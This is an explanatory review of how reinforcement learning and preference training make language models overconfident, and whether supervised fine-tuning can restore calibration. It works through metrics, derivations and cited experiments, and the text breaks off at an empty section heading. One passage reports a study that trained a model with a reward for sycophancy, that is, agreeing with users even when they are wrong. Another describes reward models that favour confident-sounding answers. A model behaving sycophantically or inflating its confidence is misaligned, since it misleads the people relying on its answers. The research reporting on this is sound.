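# Can supervised fine-tuning restore a language model's calibration after reinforcement learning?

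## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

Calibration is how closely a predictor's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Likewise, about 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated language model gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

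We can measure a language model's confidence because the model outputs probabilities. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might assign 0.85 to "Canberra" and 0.10 to "Sydney". Software samples one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

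### How training sets the probabilities

Developers shape these probabilities in stages. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its makers published every step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining stage in which the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then two much shorter stages on selected material and long documents. Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning follow, in that order. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the first three stages took about 47 days and the rest took about nine. The process varies between developers, but reinforcement learning usually comes last (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026, *Know When You're Wrong*).

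Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training a model on prompts paired with good responses. It minimises cross-entropy, the sum of −log π(token) over the tokens of the response, where π(token) is the probability the model gives that token at its position. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and a token with probability 0.05 adds 3.0, so training raises the probability of the target text. This is called maximum-likelihood training, and there is an argument that it should produce calibrated probabilities as well as good answers.

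In reinforcement learning (RL), a model trains on its own answers rather than on target text. A grader scores the answers, and the update makes high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is a second model trained on people's comparisons of answers. In RL with verifiable rewards, it is a fixed rule, such as a check that the final number is right. Both methods tend to leave the model more confident than its accuracy warrants.

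Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer relative to the others. An answer's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the update, is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

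Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer, without sampling new answers. For each answer, it computes the ratio of the model's current probability to the probability under a frozen reference copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio grows relative to the rejected answer's.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution Q is from a distribution P: D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]. It is zero when the two agree. If the right probabilities for two outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3 and a model gives 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is about 0.78. The outcome the model almost ruled out contributes 1.02, and the other contributes −0.24. Many RL recipes subtract a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification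 and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, left the penalty out of their GRPO runs, which they describe as now common practice.

### Measuring the gap

Most researchers use the definition from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1, an answer given with confidence p has probability p of being correct. Researchers can't check this directly from a finite test because hardly any two answers share exactly the same confidence. Instead, they sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy on the vertical axis against its average confidence, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident model's points fall below it.

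Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by each bin's share of the answers. For example, suppose ten answers, seven of them correct, are split into two bins.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 8 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
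| Low confidence | 2 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17. The model is overconfident in both bins, but almost all of the error comes from the high-confidence bin, which contains most of the answers.

Small differences in ECE between papers mean little, because papers bin answers differently and the choice of bins affects the result. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, while Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) used as a confidence score the output of a classifier that predicts, from a model's internal states, whether its repeated answers will agree. On the same 842 questions, they got an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

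### Good ranking, bad calibration

For most uses, a confidence score must also distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which a low ECE does not guarantee. The usual measure of this is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model could halve all its confidences and keep the same AUROC.

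Suppose a model gives 0.99 to each of the seven correct answers in the earlier ten-answer example and 0.90 to each of the three wrong ones. The model ranks all 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in the right order, so its AUROC is 1. But with one bin for each confidence level, its ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277, which is very poor. Someone who knew to set a threshold of 0.95 would catch every error, but anyone who read 0.90 as a 90% chance of being correct would be badly misled.

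Now suppose the model attaches 0.7 to all ten answers. They all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero and the score is perfectly calibrated. But the AUROC is 0.5, because a score that is the same for every answer doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Real models come close to both cases. Xie and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on seven question-answering and classification tasks and found an average AUROC of 0.806 and an ECE of 0.163. Google's Gemma 3 4B did worse on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.775 and an ECE of 0.411. Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite case in their audit, which compared several confidence signals on questions that Qwen2.5 models got right only 28% of the time. The models' stated confidence had about half the ECE of a score based on agreement among repeated answers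 (0.033 against 0.068, with ten bins), but it also had half the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy varies from bin to bin. Its ECE was low because the stated scores, after recalibration, were bunched near the average accuracy.

### Four places to read confidence

So far "confidence" has meant whatever number comes attached to an answer. In practice researchers get that number in four ways.

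Answer-token confidence is the probability the model gives to the token that states its answer. It suits multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that Anthropic's large pretrained models were well calibrated on such questions, provided the prompt listed the lettered options first. Models usually give some probability to tokens that are not valid answers, so Xie and colleagues divide by the total probability of the valid ones. If "A" has 0.45 and the other letters share 0.15, the confidence in "A" becomes 0.75. For Gemma 3 4B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, this raised AUROC from 0.457, which is worse than guessing, to 0.788.

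This method fails for free-form answers because the model splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Self-evaluation confidence avoids this problem by first getting an answer, then asking the model in a second prompt whether that answer is correct. The confidence is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Kadavath and colleagues, who used "True" and "False" instead, found that this confidence was poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt and much better calibrated with them.

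Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model writes out. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of such scores, models give a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer. On its reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against stated confidence, Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the diagonal, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's line is nearly flat because its accuracy is barely related to the number it states. Stated confidence is also the measure of confidence most sensitive to the prompt's wording. Ghosh and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 models for a number in one prompt and one of five verbal labels in another, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.13.

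The last way to measure a model's confidence is to check how often its answers agree. The researcher asks the model the same question, say, ten times with random sampling and uses the share of matching answers as its confidence. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it multiplies the computation needed for each question, and ten samples can only measure confidence in steps of 10 percentage points.

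These readings can disagree widely about the same answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on identical questions. The readings can also change in different directions. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) measured several signals on the same transcripts of short conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. One further message from the user lowered the ECE of stated confidence, raised the ECE of a score based on the answer's token probabilities, and left the ECE of self-evaluation about where it was. Tran changed the conversation rather than the training, so this does not prove that a training fix would affect only one reading, but it does make it unsafe to assume that repairing one reading repairs the others.

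The evidence for transfer between estimators is weaker than it first appears. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method for stated confidence that also improved two other estimators, labelled token probability and self-consistency. But both are based on stated confidence. The first uses the probabilities of the digits in the stated score, and the second averages stated scores.

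### Why the numbers matter in use

Calibration matters because people base decisions on these scores. Guo and colleagues gave the example of a diagnostic network that should hand a case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Likewise, a retrieval system can answer from the model's memory when confidence is high and look up documents when it is not. Xie and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, triggering a lookup when confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few scores lay between those values. An operator who wanted lookups on half the questions could not have got them with any threshold in that range.

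The values of a model's confidences matter as well as their ranking, most clearly when the model can abstain. One of the prompts used by Ghosh and colleagues gives one point for a correct answer, deducts two for a wrong one and gives zero for a pass. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. A model that answers with a confidence of 0.9 when the true rate is 0.6 loses 0.2 points per question on average, whereas passing would lose none.

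Developers rarely publish the figures that would let users check a model's calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found calibration results in none. They name one earlier exception, OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which documented how RLHF affected calibration.

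If reinforcement learning damages calibration and usually comes last in training, an obvious thing to try is a short round of supervised fine-tuning afterward. Xie and colleagues propose this, using the model's own correct answers as training text for open-ended tasks. The question is whether this can make confidence match accuracy again, and for which of the four readings, without losing the gains from reinforcement learning.

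## Why does reinforcement learning make a model overconfident?

Supervised fine-tuning penalizes a model for putting too little probability on the target text. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on which answer the model produces, so the model is not penalized for being 99% confident where 70% would be accurate. Overconfidence often increases the model's average reward, because the distribution over answers that earns the most reward usually puts nearly all its probability on one answer, even if that answer is only slightly more likely to be right than the next.

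### The best policy under a KL penalty

Researchers call a model's distribution over answers its policy. With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref)

Here x is the question, y is an answer sampled from π, r is the reward, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is a standard result:

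π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β D(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Suppose a model starts with probability 0.6 on answer A and 0.4 on answer B, A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, and β is 0.1. The odds of A over B become (0.6/0.4) × e¹⁰, or about 33,000 to 1. If B had earned the reward instead, the odds would be about 14,700 to 1 in favor of B, so the model's initial uncertainty has almost no effect on the result.

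A stronger penalty preserves more of that uncertainty. With β = 1, A has a probability of 0.80 rather than 0.99997. With no penalty, as in the GRPO runs by Yaldiz and colleagues, the best policy gives zero probability to every answer except the highest-scoring ones.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, make a similar argument for the case without a penalty. Expected accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so a policy can maximize it by giving one correct response probability 1. But a policy that splits all its probability between two correct responses has the same expected accuracy, so their conclusion that every optimal policy collapses onto one response is too strong.

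Still, gradient training does favor collapse. If we treat whole responses as separate options, an average gradient step raises the score of each correct response in proportion to its current probability. If two correct responses start at probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong ones share the rest, the likelier response's score rises twice as much, which widens its lead. Xie and colleagues describe the same compounding, in which even a slight advantage can grow into near-certainty over many updates.

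Real training runs stop before they reach the optimum. GRPO also slows down as a model becomes consistent, because a group of answers with identical rewards has zero advantages and produces no update. With groups of eight, a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time gets all eight right in about two thirds of groups, and at 99% it does so in about 92%. Updates become rarer, but on average they still raise confidence.

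### The jump at one half

The same reasoning predicts the shape of the error in self-evaluation, where a model outputs "Yes" or "No" to its own answer. Suppose a grader gives 1 if this judgment is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let p be the chance that the answer is correct, meaning the share of correct answers among cases that look alike to the model. Let q be the probability the model gives to "Yes". The expected reward is

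qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

This average reward is linear in q, so the best q is 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. At p = 0.6, a calibrated model with q = 0.6 earns 0.52 on average, while a model that always outputs "Yes" earns 0.60. With a KL penalty, the best q rises steeply around p = 0.5 instead of jumping from 0 to 1, as the table shows for a model that was perfectly calibrated before training.

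| Chance of being correct (p) | Calibrated confidence | Best confidence, β = 0.1 | Best confidence, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | any value |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1 |

At probabilities below one half, the trained model is underconfident. It assigns a probability near zero to answers that are right 40% of the time. In self-evaluation, RL makes confidence too extreme in both directions, so "overconfidence" is a slightly misleading name for the effect.

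Multiple-choice answers don't have this symmetry. If the options have chances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of being correct, the expected reward is again linear in the model's probabilities, so the best policy always picks the most likely option, with a confidence of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0.4.

Xie and colleagues saw this pattern in the open models they tested. Confidence fell toward zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one when accuracy passed some threshold. But the derivation applies directly only when training rewards the model for judging its own answers, as their GRPO run did. Most RL recipes reward only the answer, so the jump in self-evaluation would have to be a side effect of the model concentrating probability on fewer answers.

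The jump occurs because the reward is linear in q. A suitable nonlinear reward can have its maximum at q = p, and some calibration-aware RL methods are based on this.

### From training questions to new ones

Sharpening doesn't harm calibration on questions the model has learned to answer correctly, because its accuracy rises toward 1 along with its confidence. The model becomes overconfident when the higher confidence carries over to new questions without the higher accuracy.

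Ma and colleagues explain the overconfidence by noting that a model's output scores are continuous functions of its input. If training pushes one answer far ahead of the others on a question, that answer will also be far ahead on very similar questions. But correctness can change abruptly between similar questions. For example, changing one digit in an arithmetic problem barely alters the input but makes the old answer wrong.

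This explains errors on near-copies of training questions better than errors on unfamiliar ones, where broader generalization probably matters more. Training rewards decisive answers on thousands of questions, and the simplest change that fits all those updates may be for the model to answer all questions more decisively. Neither account predicts how much extra confidence a model will have on a given test.

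### When people supply the rewards

Preference training can also exaggerate the majority's preference when people disagree about which answer is better. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Developers usually fit a reward model so that A's reward exceeds B's by the log of the odds that people prefer A, which here is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58. A model that started with A and B equally likely would then choose A 98% of the time.

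DPO produces the same result without a separate reward model. Its loss is smallest when the ratio of A's probability to its probability under the reference model is 58 times the same ratio for B. If the dataset contains only one comparison of A and B, the winner is preferred in 100% of the data, and the loss keeps falling as the winner's ratio grows relative to the loser's, no matter how large the difference becomes. Only early stopping or the influence of other examples limits the change.

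In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call it preference collapse when a model favors the preferred answer more strongly than people do. They argue that this also affects multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. Three DPO-trained models had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.156 (Olmo 2 7B), 0.195 (Tulu, a version of Llama 3.1 8B) and 0.201 (Mistral 7B). Vicuna 7B, which they class as an RLHF model, had an ECE of 0.142.

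Xiao and colleagues chose these four models for their poor calibration, so the sample isn't representative. Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was decently calibrated in the same tests. The experiments also don't separate preference collapse from the other effects of preference training, so the link between preference collapse and multiple-choice confidence is plausible but unproven.

Reward models can also reward confident wording directly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a preferred and a rejected response. The researchers added a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a random low score (0 to 3) to another, with a prompt explaining the scale. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the response was one that people had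 rejected.

Under the formula for the best policy, a small bias of this kind can have a large effect. If confident wording adds 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of confident wording by e², or about 7.4. A model that used confident and cautious wording equally often before training would then use confident wording 88% of the time, whether or not its answers were right.

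Leng and colleagues found a matching change in stated confidence. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, they asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 before and after preference training. The scores were spread out after supervised fine-tuning alone, but bunched near the top after PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, the RL method most often used in RLHF) in one model family and after DPO in another.

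The best evidence that the reward model causes some of the overconfidence comes from a comparison of PPO runs in which the models were all prompted for confidence scores. Calibration was better when the researchers replaced the ordinary reward model with one trained to prefer high confidence only on good responses. A fixed rule that checks only the final answer can't cause overconfidence in this way, because the wording doesn't affect its score.

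### Confidence before and after training

The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the pretrained model had an ECE of 0.007 and the post-trained model had an ECE of 0.074. OpenAI calculated these figures from the probabilities of all four options, which probably gives a smaller error than using only the chosen answers. In the four models Xiao and colleagues tested, the error averaged over all options was 45% to 69% of the error on the chosen option.

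OpenAI's comparison also covers all of post-training, so it can't show which stage harmed calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. They sampled 50 answers per question and used the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that preference training, rather than supervised fine-tuning, caused the miscalibration, at least in this model family.

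Ma and colleagues used RL with verifiable rewards to train Qwen3-8B on math problems for about 120 GRPO steps, with its long reasoning mode turned off. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The table gives their results averaged over five math benchmarks. Positive calibration error (PCE) is a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

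| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, token-probability runs | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE, token probabilities | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| PCE, token probabilities | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.796 | 0.749 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| PCE, stated confidence | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |

ECE fell even though the model became more confident, because accuracy rose too. Ma and colleagues therefore also report PCE, which rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. So even this run doesn't show overconfidence getting worse by every measure.

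Some of these numbers are inconsistent. By the paper's formula, PCE can never be larger than ECE, but the reported PCE often is. The researchers may have averaged over only the answers in overconfident bins. If so, the rise in PCE means that those answers became more overconfident, not that there were more of them. ECE also can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. On AIME 2024, a math competition, the trained model's accuracy was 42.5%, so an average confidence of 0.98 would imply an ECE of at least 0.555, but the reported ECE is 0.370. The confidence and ECE figures must come from different scores or different questions, so the rise in average confidence from 0.88 to 0.98 is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its effect on calibration.

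### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues go further and argue that training for accuracy works against calibration in any overconfident model. They assume that a model's correct responses tend to be its more confident ones. Making correct responses more probable therefore also makes confident ones more probable, so average confidence rises, though it would have to fall for the model to become calibrated. In their proof, the gradient that increases accuracy points partly against the gradient that reduces calibration error.

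The proof treats accuracy as fixed when it calculates the calibration gradient. That is reasonable for a method that trains a model's confidence toward a recorded label, but accuracy does change during GRPO. Suppose we measure the error as the squared gap between average confidence c and accuracy a, and let both change. The inner product of the two gradients becomes

2(c − a)(Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

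Here R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and φ is the confidence in a response. Because φ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance. So for an overconfident model the inner product is never negative, and a step that raises accuracy doesn't widen the gap.

This calculation assumes that the confidence attached to each response stays the same, but GRPO changes it by changing token probabilities. The overconfidence therefore comes from sharpening, and a more accurate model isn't necessarily worse calibrated.

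### Why ranking can suffer

Sharpening doesn't lower AUROC if it keeps answers in the same order of confidence. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* that this order got worse during GRPO. They trained math versions of Qwen2.5 and measured how often a correct answer had a higher average log-probability per token than a wrong answer to the same question. Accuracy rose steadily while this measure fell.

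Wang and colleagues trace the problem to what GRPO optimizes. For any pair of answers with different rewards, the margin is the correct answer's average log-probability minus the wrong answer's. They show that the gradient of GRPO, without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation, equals the gradient for increasing the average margin. But a larger average margin doesn't guarantee that the model gets better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

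For example, if two pairs each have a margin of 0.1 and an update changes the margins to 0.9 and −0.3, the total margin rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but the share of correctly ordered pairs falls from 100% to 50%. Wang and colleagues report that GRPO tends to overfit easy examples in this way, and that both correct and wrong answers become more probable as the distribution sharpens.

The theorem shows only that ranking may fail to improve. Whether it gets worse seems to depend on the task. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, AUROC fell on average in math but rose on all three code benchmarks, from 0.659 to 0.788 in one case. When Xie and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B further GRPO training on a mix of tasks, AUROC rose by only 0.003. Both papers calculate AUROC across answers to different questions, so a model can score well by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't tell its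 good answers to a question from its bad ones.

### Models that were already overconfident

Some of the overconfidence in these studies was present before the RL run under study. Before doing any training, Ma and colleagues tested models from several families on problems from the AMC, an American math competition, and every model had an ECE above 0.3. Qwen3-4B was also poorly calibrated before Xie and colleagues trained it further, and GRPO lowered its ECE from 0.163 to 0.135. Accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8, about what we would expect if confidence had stayed roughly the same.

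However, these starting models have already had RL. According to Xie and colleagues, Alibaba trains Qwen3 models with GRPO before releasing them. A second round therefore shows only how more RL affects a model that is already confident, and its confidence may have little room to rise.

A short run may also be too weak to clearly affect calibration. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two epochs of GRPO on Qwen3-8B with a reward for sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user even when the user is wrong. ECE rose by only 0.006, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), although one would expect this reward to be especially bad for calibration.

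Supervised fine-tuning may cause some of the remaining overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that post-training as a whole, usually supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, significantly degrades calibration. The Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues suggests that the supervised stage does less harm, but it covers only one model family. If supervised fine-tuning can damage calibration before RL, a second round afterward won't necessarily repair it.

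## Why should maximum-likelihood training give calibrated probabilities?

Supervised fine-tuning might restore calibration after RL because its loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies of the answers in its training data. A model that minimizes this loss should therefore be calibrated. The mathematics is correct, but it depends on conditions that real fine-tuning often doesn't meet, and supervised fine-tuning can then cause overconfidence itself.

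### From cross-entropy to true frequencies

Let P(y|x) be the share of the training data in which question x has answer y, and let π(y|x) be the probability the model gives that answer. The average cross-entropy for the question is

−Σ P(y|x) log π(y|x)

Adding and subtracting Σ P(y|x) log P(y|x) splits this into two terms:

H(P) + D(P‖π)

The first term, H(P) = −Σ P log P, is the entropy of the answers, which measures how unpredictable they are and which training can't change. The second is the KL divergence between the data and the model, which is zero only when the two agree. Lowering the average cross-entropy therefore brings the model's probabilities closer to the frequencies in the data. Xie and colleagues base their case for supervised fine-tuning on this derivation, on the condition that the training data is representative of the task.

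Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Squared error is also a proper scoring rule, but the usual 0/1 reward in RL is not. Suppose the right answer to a certain type of question is "yes" 70% of the time, and the model can't tell which questions are the exceptions. The table shows what happens on average for different values of q, the probability the model gives to "yes".

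| q | Cross-entropy | Excess over the minimum (KL divergence) | 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.082 | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.154 | 0.660 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 | 0.696 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite | 0.700 |

If seven answers in ten are "yes" and the model gives "yes" probability q, cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.7. It grows without limit as q approaches 1, because the model then gives almost no probability to "no", which is the answer three times in ten. The reward has no such minimum or maximum at 0.7 and keeps rising as q approaches 1.

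Training settles at 0.7 because the upward and downward updates cancel there. A model computes q from an output score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher q. Each "yes" example raises the logit in proportion to 1 − q, and each "no" example lowers it in proportion to q. With ten examples at q = 0.7, seven upward steps of 0.3 cancel three downward steps of 0.7. At q = 0.99, the upward steps add up to only 0.07 and the downward steps to 2.97, so an overconfident model gets a strong push back toward 0.7. The average RL update on the same questions is proportional to 0.4q(1 − q), which is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so on average RL keeps raising q. The strong downward push in supervised training is probably the best reason to expect that even a short round of fine-tuning could reduce overconfidence.

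Suppose the questions are an even mix of two groups, with "yes" correct 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. A model that can't separate the groups does best by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7 on every question. If it learns to separate them, its average cross-entropy falls from 0.611 to 0.509. Training on cross-entropy therefore favors better ranking as well as better calibration.

### Calibration without the best possible model

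The derivation describes the best possible predictor, which no real model reaches. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that minimizing a proper loss does not guarantee that a real model's predictions are calibrated, though many people assume it does.

Their counterexample uses logistic regression, a simple model that fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. Half the data points have the label 0 and are spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have the label 1 and are spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two labels are equally common, so the true probability of label 1 there is 0.5. But the S-shaped curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives a probability of about 0.79 at the point 0.9. Logistic regression could also predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the cross-entropy would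 be higher.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its output would lower its expected loss. For example, suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to many answers and only 70% of them are correct. Changing each 0.9 to 0.7 would cut the cross-entropy on these answers from 0.765 to 0.611. Because the adjustment can't use the question, a perfectly calibrated predictor can still be far from the best one possible.

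Real models are at best nearly calibrated, so the main theorem relates two quantities. The gap G is the largest reduction in expected cross-entropy from an adjustment that changes gradually with the logit. The smooth calibration error S is a version of calibration error without bins. It is the largest possible average of w × (y − q), where y is the outcome (1 or 0), q is the prediction and w is a weight between −1 and 1 that also changes gradually with the logit. For any predictor of yes-or-no outcomes,

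2S² ≤ G ≤ 4S

A small gap therefore guarantees a small calibration error, though the guarantee is loose. If adjustments could lower the loss by at most 0.02, S could still be as high as 0.1. To guarantee an S of at most 0.01, the gap must be no larger than 0.0002.

The theorem doesn't prove that neural networks reach a small gap, but Błasiok and colleagues offer an informal reason why they might. A few extra layers could compute any gradual adjustment to a network's predictions, so a large network that has trained until no easy gains remain should be close to calibrated. Logistic regression can't make these adjustments because it has no extra layers.

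If a model's confidence is systematically too extreme after RL, a simple adjustment would lower its cross-entropy, and supervised fine-tuning should find that adjustment early. But the adjustment has to be right for new questions as well as for the training set.

### From tokens to meanings

Fine-tuning sets the probabilities of tokens, but users care about answers, which can be worded in several ways. Nakkiran and colleagues extend the mathematics to what they call semantic calibration, in which a model's confidence is the total probability of every wording of its most likely answer. If that answer is Paris, its confidence includes the probabilities of both "Paris" and "It's Paris".

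Suppose this probability is 0.7 but the answer is correct only 60% of the time. Scaling down the probability of every wording of the most likely answer by the same factor, and scaling up all other probabilities to compensate, could lower the confidence to 0.6. This would reduce the average cross-entropy by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss.

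A language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to make this adjustment from the first token. To make "Paris" less likely as an answer, it must estimate, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up at "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues therefore conjecture that cross-entropy training makes a model semantically calibrated when the model can easily predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. The model doesn't need to predict which answer is correct. They prove some steps toward this conjecture, but assume that training finds every adjustment that is easy to learn.

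They draw three predictions from it:

- Pretrained models should be semantically calibrated.
- RL and preference training can break this calibration, because they don't minimize cross-entropy.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, can also break it, because the model often can't predict its answer before it has done the work.

The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two math datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They prompted the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on some questions, with a chain of thought.

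Nearly all pretrained models, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. The more accurate models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones. Many of the post-trained versions were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

Chain of thought instead made pretrained models underconfident on math. On GSM8K, the most common sampled answer was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers, so confidence was well below accuracy. Post-trained models using chain of thought were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct problems.

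Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained a small add-on for each of five sizes of pretrained Qwen2.5 model to produce the model's eventual GSM8K answer immediately. Calibration error was low where the add-on could closely match the distribution of the model's answers. The match was poor and the error high only in the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model's full-sentence answers. This fits the conjecture, but there were only 15 cases, and much of the pattern comes from the difference between chain of thought and the other two answer styles.

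The same reasoning should apply to supervised fine-tuning, which also minimizes cross-entropy. But there is much less direct evidence for this, and it comes only from the Mistral 7B comparison, where supervised fine-tuning did less harm than DPO. The conjecture also covers only confidence measured by repeated sampling, not confidence scores that the model writes out.

### What the targets have to measure

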